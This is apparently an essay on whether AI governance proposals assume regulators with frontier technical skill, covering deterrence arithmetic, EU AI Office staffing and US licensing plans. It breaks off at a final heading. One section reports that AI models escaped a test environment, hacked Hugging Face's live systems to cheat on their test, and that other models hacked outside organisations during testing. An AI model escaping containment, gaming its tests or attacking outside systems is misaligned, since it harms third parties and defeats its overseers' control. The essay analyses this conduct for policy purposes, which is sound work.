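# Do AI Governance Proposals Assume Regulators with Frontier Technical Skill?

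## What a regulator needs in order to enforce a rule

AI governance is the body of laws, public institutions and voluntary commitments through which governments and companies try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Much recent work on it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training determines most of what such a model can do before any customer uses it, and many governance plans therefore give a public body a technical job at that early stage. Depending on the plan, officials test the models themselves, decide which models may go on sale, or judge the work of private firms that check them. Each of these jobs seems to require frontier technical skill, the ability to test and judge frontier models about as well as their developers can.

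Whether that is too much to ask depends on the government. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, but the risks reach every country where people can use them. A regulator in Washington deals with developers whose offices, staff and money are within reach of its country's courts, but a regulator in Nairobi or Santiago does not. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the European Union as a bloc. It says each must govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". This slightly overstates the problem, since any state can set conditions on what companies sell within its borders, but none of the twenty can stop a frontier model from being trained.

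A proposal may suit the few states that host frontier developers but not other states, and writers on the subject can conflate the two cases. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined mostly American proposals and agencies, and held that their framework has "global applicability". The framework may apply globally, but the answers it gives will differ considerably between countries.

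### What evaluation, audit and licensing leave to the state

An evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves. In red-teaming, for instance, testers attack a model to try to make it misbehave, while a human uplift test measures how much the model adds to what a user could already achieve. A state that runs evaluations itself needs access to the model, computing power, and people who can design the tests. If the developer runs the tests and reports the results, the state still needs someone who can tell whether the tests were thorough.

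Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in their sample, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap where a rule offers a choice. The great majority name a kind of test but don't specify what result would count as failing. This requires more skill from the regulator, because the official who reads the report has to set the threshold.

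An audit is an independent check of a system or firm against a standard, with documented findings. The state can leave the testing to others, but it still has to write or adopt the standard, decide who may act as an auditor, make sure the auditors are honest, and act on bad reports. Even a well-staffed government can struggle to write the standard. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of AI tools that employers use in hiring. According to Guha and colleagues, the city then delayed enforcement twice because so many people commented or asked what the audit had to contain. The final rule of April 2023 named specific measures, such as a ratio comparing how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. A standard for a frontier model would be harder to write, because hiring tools have one narrow use and no one can list all the uses of a frontier model.

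Licensing forbids an activity until an authority has approved it. Guha and colleagues divide the state's part into four tasks: define the criteria, approve applicants, watch for violations and revoke licences. Unlike with driving licences, someone must also decide when an update is large enough to require a new application, because developers update their models often. Licensing probably requires more judgement from officials than an audit rule does, but it puts them in a stronger position, since the developer must supply the evidence and loses out if approval is delayed. Registration is a lighter requirement, under which a firm files information about itself or its product and the authority need not approve anything.

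Some writers say explicitly that all this takes expertise inside government. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical research and talent that AI governance requires, calls for more technical expertise in governing institutions to inform priorities, turn them into concrete policies and enforce those policies. It warns that gaps in tools and talent could make regulation counterproductive. Guha and colleagues also doubt that the US government can hire, train and keep enough technical staff to run a licensing system.

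### From a breach to a penalty

Enforcing a rule takes more than expertise. A state has to notice a breach, prove it, successfully defend its order on appeal, and then collect the fine or make the firm change what it does.

Depending on the rule, a regulator may need a laboratory to notice a breach, or only a complaint from a user, a leak from an employee or a newspaper story. If a rule forbids releasing a model that can help someone make a nerve agent, only expert testing may reveal a breach. If it requires every developer to file a safety report by a certain date, a clerk can spot a breach by checking whether each report arrived on time.

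Technical skill matters most when the regulator has to prove its case to a tribunal against the developer's own experts. Even then, the regulator needs legal power to demand documents and access, which engineering skill cannot replace.

To handle appeals, a regulator needs lawyers, careful procedure and courts that reach decisions. Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, shows how much can stall at this point. Its Data Protection Commission, which enforces the law on personal data, had imposed fines of about €4.04 billion by April 2026. Under Irish law, no fine is payable until a court confirms it, and the regulator cannot collect while an appeal is pending. The Irish Times, in *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026), reported that companies had paid €20 million, or about half of one percent. The regulator said that most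 of the unpaid cases were under appeal, so much of the money may still be collected. But some of the fines date from 2021, even though Ireland is a rich country and its regulator had already found and proved the breaches to its own satisfaction.

To collect from a firm, a regulator needs leverage, meaning something it can withhold or impose that the firm cares about, such as market access, a licence or a fine it can enforce. A company with no office or bank account in a country can ignore a bill from that country's government, but it will find it harder to ignore losing its customers there.

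Enforcement capacity consists of the staff, money, skill, legal powers, working courts and political backing a state needs to carry out every step of enforcement. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores national AI policies on a similar list, including legal authority, dedicated funding, technical and legal expertise, and coordination between agencies. A policy can score well on these criteria and still fail because it lacks political backing. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research* lists a lack of political will among the limits on deterrence, along with scarce resources, the difficulty of detecting offences, and offenders' ingenuity.

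### The arithmetic of deterrence

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a choice like any other, in which a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources elsewhere. The number of offences then depends on the probability of conviction, the size of the punishment, and other influences such as the income available from legal work. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, only the probability multiplied by the punishment matters. Economists apply the same reasoning to companies. *Certainty of Punishment* describes the standard model, in which firms violate regulations when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

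Splitting Becker's single probability along the steps of enforcement gives a formula that is easier to use on a regulator:

Expected penalty = P(detect) × P(prove) × P(collect) × fine

P(detect) is the chance that the state notices a breach. P(prove) is the chance that it can prove a breach it has noticed, and P(collect) is the chance that a proven case ends in payment, after any appeal. A firm that cares only about money obeys if the penalty multiplied by these three probabilities is larger than its gain from breaking the rule.

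Suppose the fine is 50 million dollars and the gain is 5 million. The probabilities below are invented, to show how the parts interact.

| Regulator | P(detect) | P(prove) | P(collect) | Expected penalty | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 million | Yes |
| Weak state | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 million | No |
| Weak state, three times as good at proof | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 million | No |
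| Weak state, better at proof and detection | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 6.75 million | Yes |
| Weak state, better at detection and collection | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6 million | Yes |

If the weak state tripled its chance of proving a breach, say by hiring excellent engineers, the expected penalty would still be little more than half the gain. Even certain proof would raise it only to 3 million. The engineers could bring the penalty above the gain if they also helped the state notice breaches it would otherwise miss, which they might do with frontier models. But the state could also get there without improving its chance of proof, by hearing about more breaches and collecting more of its fines. So when a regulator fails, one has to ask which factor was missing before blaming a shortage of experts.

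In field data on environmental crime, the gap between the gain from a breach and the expected penalty is far wider than in the table. *Crime pays*, a summary by the Center for International Forestry Research (CIFOR) of a 2004 study by Anita Akella and Jim Cannon, describes illegal timber shipments from Papua in Indonesia. One shipload could earn up to $100,000. Police detected about 3 percent of the ships. Of those caught, 80 percent paid nothing and the rest typically paid about $1,000, so the expected penalty was $6 per shipment. If police had caught every ship and nothing else had changed, it would have been $200. In the Philippines, according to ScienceBlog's account of the same research, fishing with dynamite and cyanide brought in an average of $70.57 a trip, against a deterrent worth nine cents. None of these breaches was hard to understand, and CIFOR notes that a large boat full of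 logs is easy to spot. Enforcement is often weakest in the steps after arrest.

Raising the fine may not make up for weak enforcement. The weak state in the table could deter the firm by setting the fine above 278 million, without improving anything else, but a larger fine may also be harder to impose. Becker raised the possibility that judges and juries become less willing to convict when penalties are severe, and a company facing a ruinous fine has a strong reason to appeal it or leave the country. Governments may still prefer harsher penalties because more police and judges cost public money. Becker observed that Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and many "Communist and underdeveloped countries" in the 1960s, punished convicts severely but convicted few offenders. *Post-Crackdown Effectiveness of Field-Based Forest Law Enforcement in the Brazilian Amazon*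 notes that later economists identified further conditions under which high fines compensate poorly for a low chance of enforcement.

The formula also omits speed, which deterrence theory treats as a third element alongside likelihood and severity. A fine that arrives after five years of litigation deters less than one due next month. The formula also leaves out damage to reputation, which companies worry about too. Where the sanction is a block on the product, the formula should replace the fine with the value of the market the firm would lose, which may be far larger and which nobody has to collect.

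### Three ways a rule can respond to weak enforcement

Some rules show graceful degradation, which means they lose effect gradually as enforcement capacity falls, without collapsing or causing harm. American rules on reporting the results of clinical trials are a fair example. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55 percent of sampled trials violated the federal requirements, although late reporting could bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health had avoided punishing anyone, yet roughly 45 percent of the trials complied. Some sponsors would no doubt have reported without a rule, but even an incomplete register is useful to doctors.

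Collapse is a sudden loss of a rule's effect once the regulator's capacity drops below some level. Under the deterrence formula, a single firm that stands to gain 5 million by breaking a rule obeys it when the expected penalty is 5.1 million but not when it is 4.9 million. If the same rule covers thousands of firms with different amounts at stake, each drop in enforcement leads only a few more of them to break it. Frontier AI has a small number of developers with a great deal at stake, so it looks more like the single-firm case. This is an inference from the formula, and a developer that cares about its reputation may comply more than the formula predicts.

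A rule can leave people worse off than no rule would by giving them false assurance. Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, required large banks to disclose their internal risk models and demonstrate compliance. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) says that regulators systematically lacked the technical capacity to assess whether the models did what the banks claimed, and that the consequences became visible only in the financial crisis of 2008. The crisis had many causes, so this case cannot show how much harm the lack of skill caused. But it weakens any assumption that rich countries are safe from the problem, and it is uncomfortably similar to a regulator accepting an AI developer's own safety tests.

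Officials can also abuse the law. An official who cannot evaluate a model can still refuse it a licence, whether to extract a bribe or to punish a critic of the government. Guha and colleagues cite one account of American occupational licensing in which new licence requirements for doctors, cosmetologists and plumbers, combined with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools, sharply reduced the number of Black Americans in those trades. Corruption can also let offenders go free. Medina, Grossman and colleagues (2022), in *Where are the weakest links in the illegal wildlife trade enforcement chain?*, warn that corruption inside law enforcement agencies can undermine their ability to investigate and prosecute.

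### Low capacity for what?

Classing countries as strong or weak is a poor way to predict whether they will enforce a rule. The FDA let those trial sponsors off, but it had also approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024. The United States did more than any other country to create the international controls on money laundering, yet *The policy construction of illegal markets* puts US money-laundering convictions at barely 1,000 a year, against a likely flow of hundreds of billions of dollars. "Low-capacity" therefore describes an agency and a task better than it describes a country. In this sense, a low-capacity state is one whose agencies lack much of what the task requires.

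Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute run capability tests, red-teaming and human uplift studies on frontier systems, which is about as close to frontier technical skill as any government comes. But companies choose which models to submit, and the Institute has no statutory mandate and cannot make a developer change anything. Schwab and colleagues found the same arrangement in almost every jurisdiction in their sample that has an evaluation body; only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. They conclude that outside the EU the gap is in authority rather than capability. Their sample consists largely of regionally advanced economies, so the conclusion may not carry over to poorer states, which can easily lack both authority and capability. It also doesn't settle the matter for every agency within the sample. Nigeria's regulators have fined Meta, but the country has not yet passed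 the bill under which one of them would accredit AI auditors.

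## The EU AI Act: a small evaluation team and a design that poorer states copy

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is the only body in Schwab and colleagues' sample that can act on its evaluation findings. It enforces the sections of the 2024 AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Every company that provides such a model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some models are also classed as posing systemic risk, based partly on the computing power used to train them. Their providers must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, keep them secure and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

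### What each power requires of the staff

The Office's mildest power is to demand documents, such as technical descriptions, summaries of training data and reports on what a model can do. A lawyer or an administrator can check which required documents are missing and request them, but it takes a specialist to see that the tests in a report were too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. A voluntary Code of Practice spares the staff some of this work, because companies can follow it to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, and X accepted only the chapter on safety and security. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission has promised to trust signatories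 more and to send the others more requests. This is a sensible way to ration a small staff's time, although signing the Code is weak evidence that a company's model is safe.

If the documents don't settle the matter, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so after a formal alert from its Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent members according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Such an evaluation requires frontier technical skill in the full sense. The Act lets the Office appoint outside experts, including Panel members, but an official still has to choose them, tell them what to look for and recognise a poor report. There may also be too few experts to hire. Christoph describes the Office's unit for the riskiest models as small, and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner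 still".

Testers need access to the model, and the Office can demand it through the interface that programmers use or by other means, including source code. Officials also have to know what to ask for here, because a company's ordinary interface may show only how a model behaves with its safeguards on. To find out what the model could do without them, officials must request a different version. Before demanding access, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company describes its own tests and safeguards. Officials can learn a lot this way, but they are relying on information from the company they supervise.

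When the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the provider to comply or to reduce the risk. Designing a remedy for a company's model may be harder than finding the fault, but the Act lets the provider propose its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. The company's engineers then design the remedy, and the officials only have to judge whether it is good enough. If they can't judge it, they may make an ineffective commitment binding.

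In the most serious cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. This takes little engineering. A company that runs its model as an online service can block European customers quickly, though nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The hard part is building a case that will stand up in court and withstanding anger from the model's users and, if the company is American, from the US government.

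Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The Commission needs investigators and lawyers to impose a fine, and it has employed both for decades in competition cases. An amendment of July 2026 added powers of inspection and sealing, and penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The new powers and penalties seem to apply to AI products under the Office's direct supervision, such as those inside the largest online platforms, and not to models as such.

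So the Act does assume frontier technical skill, but the Office can get much of it by hiring outsiders to run the tests. The officials who commission the tests still need enough skill to use the results, and the Commission itself must decide on any order or fine.

### Whom the staff figures count

Published staff figures for the Office look inconsistent because some cover the whole Office and others a single unit. On 30 July 2026, Soares reported, citing a Commission official, that 145 people worked there in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Those two teams enforce the rules on models, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts their combined staff at 71.

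The safety unit examines how companies manage the dangers of their most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36, which must be the same team. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, had earlier told the European Parliament that it had more than 40 people. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the New York Times counted about 40 in September. The differences could come from turnover, vacancies or different ways of counting contractors. About 40 people assess frontier models for the EU, and about 30 others handle the rest of the enforcement.

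The call for 160 staff by 2030 covers only these enforcers, not the whole Office. Christoph traces it to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, attributes the same target to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts, and compares it with the team of 36. The target should therefore be compared with the 36 to 40 people now in that role, or with 71 if the compliance unit is included. Comparing it with the Office's total of 145 would wrongly suggest that the target has almost been met. The two are easy to confuse because Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* used the number 160 in 2025 for the staff of the entire Office.

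The AI Office will probably gain staff, but this is not certain. Just before enforcement, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, described the Office as expanding by 38 people. Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed those 38 posts and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported an earlier plan for 53 posts.

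The Office has still grown quickly. In early 2025 Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff, including about 30 who worked on implementing the Act. He argued that implementation needed more than 200, and noted that Britain's institute for AI safety already had more than 150 people and no comparable law to enforce. The British institute also started with £100 million, more than double the Office's €46.5 million, and could ignore many of the usual civil service procedures. Transformer found that at least two of the Office's staff had moved to the British institute in 2025.

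Whether 40 specialists are too few depends on what they try to do. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the small number of companies with the most capable models. If there were ten such companies, each would get four specialists, enough to read reports closely and commission some tests, but not to repeat a developer's own evaluations. The July amendment widens the Office's work instead, making it the sole supervisor of AI inside very large platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, and of products that a company builds on its own model.

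### The first requests and complaints

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected companies to have checked whether the Act covered their models, drafted the documents, appointed a representative and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. An official can send such questions and log the replies without running a model, so the Office started with the work that depends least on its specialists, though it will need them to judge the answers on systemic risk.

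The requests, made three weeks into the new regime, used one of the Office's formal powers and were a firmer step than some had expected. Shortly before, the Office had described informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool, with formal powers to follow if the talks failed, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

A regulator with few testers can also rely on other people to notice breaches, and the Office now has three channels for this. Members of the public can use the first to complain about AI products that the Office supervises, but not to accuse a company of breaking the rules on models. Firms that build products on somebody else's model can make that accusation through the second. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can report a provider anonymously through the third, a whistleblower tool that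 the Commission launched in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

The channel for firms may see little use. A firm has to give its name, the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and the model's provider can read the file to defend itself. Under those conditions, few small companies will want to accuse a supplier they depend on. The whistleblower tool is more promising for frontier models, because employees see a company's tests before release and can explain what they mean. In the deterrence formula, an informed insider raises the chances of both detection and proof, and costs the state almost nothing.

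### The escape into Hugging Face

In July 2026, less than two weeks before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. According to Stan, the models used a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, to cheat on the test they were taking. On 31 July Anthropic said that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. The Commission lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that providers must address, so these incidents looked like the kind of failure the Act was meant to prevent.

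The breach may nevertheless fall outside the Act, which generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang of The New York Times, whose reporting Uuk summarises, considered the case murky for this reason. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) says that some lawyers think the Act does not cover such testing at all. The exemption is reasonable for most products, since a prototype in a laboratory cannot hurt a customer, but it suits frontier models badly because a model that can hack its way out of a test can harm outsiders before its release.

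On the other side, one can plausibly argue that the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and keep them secure, and that careless evaluations breach at least one of these duties. This argument is strongest for a model that is already on sale. A company can answer that it was testing a new version, or testing for research, and the Commission would then have to establish which model ran in which test and when it reached the European market. Also, when the models escaped, the duties had applied for almost a year, but the power to punish a breach had not yet taken effect.

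By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the episode as the first test of the new powers. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) covered the questioning alongside a call from civil society groups for full enforcement. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

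### Staff, law or political will?

The companies announced the escapes, so the Commission learned about them despite its shortage of specialists. It also didn't need an evaluation to establish that models had attacked outside systems. If anything, this case suits its staff, many of whom come from cybersecurity. The shortage will matter more if an investigation opens, because the Commission would have to show that the companies' precautions were inadequate, and the companies' engineers know those test environments far better than any official. It would also have mattered more if the companies had kept quiet, since no one can say how many similar incidents a team of 40 would find on its own.

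The law was a more immediate obstacle, and more engineers wouldn't have helped with it. Until August the Commission had no power to compel answers, and afterwards it faced an exemption that might cover the whole incident.

There are also signs of political hesitation, though it is harder to measure. Satariano and Kang, drawing on more than 20 interviews, found that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and her colleagues had not decided whether to step up regulation, given what it could cost Europe economically and geopolitically if other countries didn't follow. President Trump had already responded to an €890 million fine on Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act, by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatening that it would pay "a very big price". An association of small European technology firms described Europe's response to the Hugging Face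 intrusion as silence. By October, Voss, a member of von der Leyen's party, was saying publicly that enforcement of the AI Act fell short of what he wanted.

But the Commission did fine Google, and its pace on AI resembles its pace under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph says that the platform duties took effect in August 2023 and that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, though none of its cases led to a fine in the first year. A formal AI investigation in December 2026 would come four months after the powers began, which is not slow for a legal authority, even if models change a good deal in that time.

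In this episode, the law seems to have constrained the Commission most, followed by politics and, further behind, staffing. That ranking may not hold for the Act as a whole. Satariano and Kang report that tight staffing and budgets have hampered enforcement generally, and routine supervision requires far more specialist work than an incident the company has already admitted.

### The design outside Brussels

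The AI Office enforces only part of the Act. National authorities in the 27 member states are responsible for most AI products, including systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of what they are used for. Member states had until August 2025 to set up these authorities. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) reports that only eight had formally designated their enforcement bodies. In March 2026, *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński) found that most EU countries were still working out how to enforce the Act. In August 2026, the Commission was still reminding governments to designate their authorities and fund them properly. The technical standards that companies need were also late, and the EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027.

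If rich states with decades of regulatory experience struggle with this structure, poorer states will probably struggle more. Chowdhury and Das, two former civil servants from Bangladesh who now study AI at the University of Melbourne, compared four governments' promises with what existed in April 2026.

| Country | Plan | Promised institutions | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | National AI policy, early 2026 | Seven regulatory bodies, and an independent oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers | Proposed |
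| Ghana | National AI strategy, launched October 2023 | Responsible AI Office | Cabinet approved the strategy in February 2026; no office |
| Rwanda | National AI policy, approved April 2023 | Responsible AI Office | Not open |
| Indonesia | National AI strategy, 2020 | AI Ethics Council | Does not exist |

Bangladesh's policy also calls for impact assessments of high-risk systems and a national large language model. Income per person there is about $2,800 a year, and the government's main databases cannot exchange data. Chowdhury and Das expect one of the new bodies, a data governance authority, to open with about a dozen officials on loan from an existing ministry division, most of whom would know nothing about machine learning. An impact assessment of a credit-scoring or facial recognition system still takes staff who know how to carry one out, even though the policy doesn't require anyone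 to evaluate frontier models as the AI Office does.

Rwanda estimated that its AI policy would cost $76.5 million over five years, and by 2023 it had raised $1.2 million, less than 2 percent. The government had only approved the policy that April, so the figure covers only early fundraising. Rwanda has made more progress on basics such as internet access, with the share of people online rising from 26 percent in 2020 to 62 percent in 2024. Its policy concentrates on a few practical problems in health care, farming and rural services. In Indonesia, the trouble lies with the government's own systems rather than with frontier developers. In 2024 the National Data Centre suffered a major breach while the government was introducing facial recognition for the police without a legal framework.

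Not all of these plans can be copies of the AI Act. Indonesia published its strategy before the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and Rwanda and Ghana published theirs before the EU adopted it in June 2024. Only the Bangladeshi policy is late enough to draw on the finished law, and Chowdhury and Das think it reads like something Brussels might have written. Other outsiders also offered models. Germany's development agency and UNESCO advised Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh, and Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's strategy, which drew on a Google report recommending that the government put its computing in the cloud. Governments generally borrowed plans from institutions with far more money and staff, or from a company with a commercial interest.

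The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call the general problem isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the form of a successful institution without its function. In *Building State Capability* (2017), they explain that donors, investors and foreign officials can easily check that a country has passed a law or founded an agency, but find it hard to observe whether the agency does its job. A government can therefore win money and approval with the form alone. Civil servants who spend years building real ability get little credit, so the imitation can last indefinitely. The book also warns about "premature load bearing", in which a new organisation receives tasks far beyond its ability and fails at them before it has had time to learn.

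Bangladesh's seven bodies may have both problems. Mimicry fits the other three countries less well, because the promised offices in Ghana and Rwanda and the council in Indonesia don't exist even in outward form. Delay alone doesn't prove mimicry either, since 19 EU members also missed their own deadline. Stronger evidence would show that a government gained from its announcement and lost nothing by failing to follow it up. Chowdhury and Das argue that this happens, since an unenforced policy makes a government look ready for AI and leads investors to think a working regulator exists. They also believe that it gives citizens false assurance about how well the state protects them. They give no evidence that citizens have changed their behaviour, and the effect may be small in a country where few people have heard of the policy.

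### Pooling scarce experts

Even a small central office can be a sensible response to a shortage of specialists. If the EU divided the 38 people in its safety unit equally among the member states, each would get one or two, too few to evaluate anything. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, think the EU was wise to centralise the enforcement of its model rules for this reason. In their view, centralisation eases but does not remove the recruitment problem each member state would otherwise face. It also avoids a weakness in the EU's data protection law, under which 27 national authorities with unequal funding have enforced the same rules inconsistently. By this standard, Bangladesh has copied the wrong part of the design, because seven bodies would compete for the country's few specialists. Chowdhury and Das recommend a single well-funded regulator with real authority, which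 would begin with two or three sectors.

Central enforcement also carries a political risk that staff figures don't show. Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act against the provider of a general-purpose model, so a foreign government that wants to stop a case has to pressure only one institution. If the commissioners back down, no other authority can take over, whereas under data protection law a determined authority in one country may act while another hesitates.

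EU countries have also pooled their markets, so a developer that defies the AI Office risks losing access to 27 countries at once. That threat makes companies respond to the office's requests. Even if Bangladesh gathered all its machine learning experts into one excellent agency, it would have little to threaten OpenAI with. Hacker and colleagues accept that countries without frontier developers will find it hard to regulate the makers of models, and suggest that they form coalitions to influence international technical standards. They are more hopeful about regulating local companies that adapt foreign models for banks, clinics or schools. These firms have offices and bank accounts that the state can reach, they are too small to outbid the government for every engineer, and supervising them takes skills much closer to those of ordinary software development.

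## Licensing frontier models: the proposals and the United States in 2026

A company can sell a general-purpose model in the EU without prior approval, and the AI Office looks for faults afterwards. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to satisfy an official first. The state would no longer have to prove that a model is dangerous, but officials would have to approve or reject every frontier model, and either decision requires judging what the model can do.

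Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues made an early case for licences in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted experts to write safety standards, regulators to learn more about what developers were doing, and governments to enforce the standards. If necessary, a government would require a licence for any frontier model whose risk to public safety exceeded some threshold. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other US senators proposed a narrower system. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a frontier model, and would receive one of several tiers of licence based on tests of how much the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

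*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares these two plans with three others that also centre on the United States: OpenAI's account of how it manages risk, a plan by the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups, and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed.

### From application to withdrawal

Put together, the licensing plans imply a procedure with six steps.

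| Step | What the developer does | What the official must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Reports the model and the computing power behind it | Whether the model needs a licence |
| Evidence | Submits its tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards | Whether the tests were hard enough to reveal a danger |
| Assessment | Gives government or outside testers access | Whose results to believe if they differ |
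| Decision | Argues that the remaining risk is acceptable | Whether it is, and on what conditions |
| Monitoring | Reports incidents and updates | Whether they change the earlier conclusion |
| Withdrawal | Stops the service and proposes a repair | Whether the danger justifies stopping, and whether the repair works |

From the second row on, the official has to accept the developer's technical judgement or overrule it. The application can be simpler if the law sets a threshold in computing power, because a clerk can compare the reported figure with the limit. However, *Position* pointed out in 2024 that no method existed for verifying whether someone was training a large model. The senators' framework would therefore also make the companies that sell computing power report large purchases. If the threshold instead depends on what a model can do, officials need test results before they know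 whether the licensing rules apply.

The evidence is hard to judge because a poor score can mean a weak model or a weak test. The think tank IFP, which estimated the cost of the US government's testing needs, explains that a model's performance depends increasingly on the software built around it, so testers have to try many set-ups to find the best it can do. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. *Position* found that no evaluation existed in 2024 for many kinds of risk.

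Even perfect tests would not settle whether to grant a licence, because they can't determine how much danger the public should tolerate. An official can legitimately tolerate less than the developer does. But to refuse a licence on the ground that the developer has misread its own test results, the authority needs testers whose opinion would withstand a challenge.

The authority also has to make this judgement repeatedly. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to keep reassessing their models after release, and to strengthen the safeguards or return to an earlier version where necessary. Each time a user finds a way around the safeguards, the authority must decide whether to ignore it, demand a fix or suspend the licence. In June 2026 the US government faced this decision without a licensing law.

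### How openly the proposals plan for expertise

Four of the five proposals that Narayanan and colleagues examined depend on a government with enough talent and capacity for technical tasks such as setting standards. These tasks require less skill than testing a frontier model, but many governments still could not do them. The comparison leaves unclear whether the proposals assume that the government already has these abilities or that it will acquire them.

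Writers on licensing are open about assuming this expertise. *Position* states the need in its full title, *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, and discusses "shortages of technical talent in governance institutions". Anderljung and colleagues list preconditions for their plan, including enough time and resources for auditors to work rigorously. Narayanan and colleagues write that if the assumption about government talent is false, most of the plans will need extra provisions to train, attract and keep people.

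Most of the plans are much vaguer about who will do the work and what it will cost. The senators left open whether the oversight body would be a new agency, an existing one or a committee of several agencies, and they named no penalty for breaking the rules. Narayanan and colleagues' summary of the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues includes subsidies to help small developers with the cost of a licence, but no budget for the licensing authority. In the Center for American Progress' 2026 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner asks Congress for hearings, disclosure rules, court review and a temporary power to restrict models, but doesn't discuss who would test them.

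IFP did work out the cost, though for a testing centre rather than a licensing authority. It also described how the government responded without such a centre when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, in April 2026. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that protects America's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

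### From a voluntary framework to an export ban

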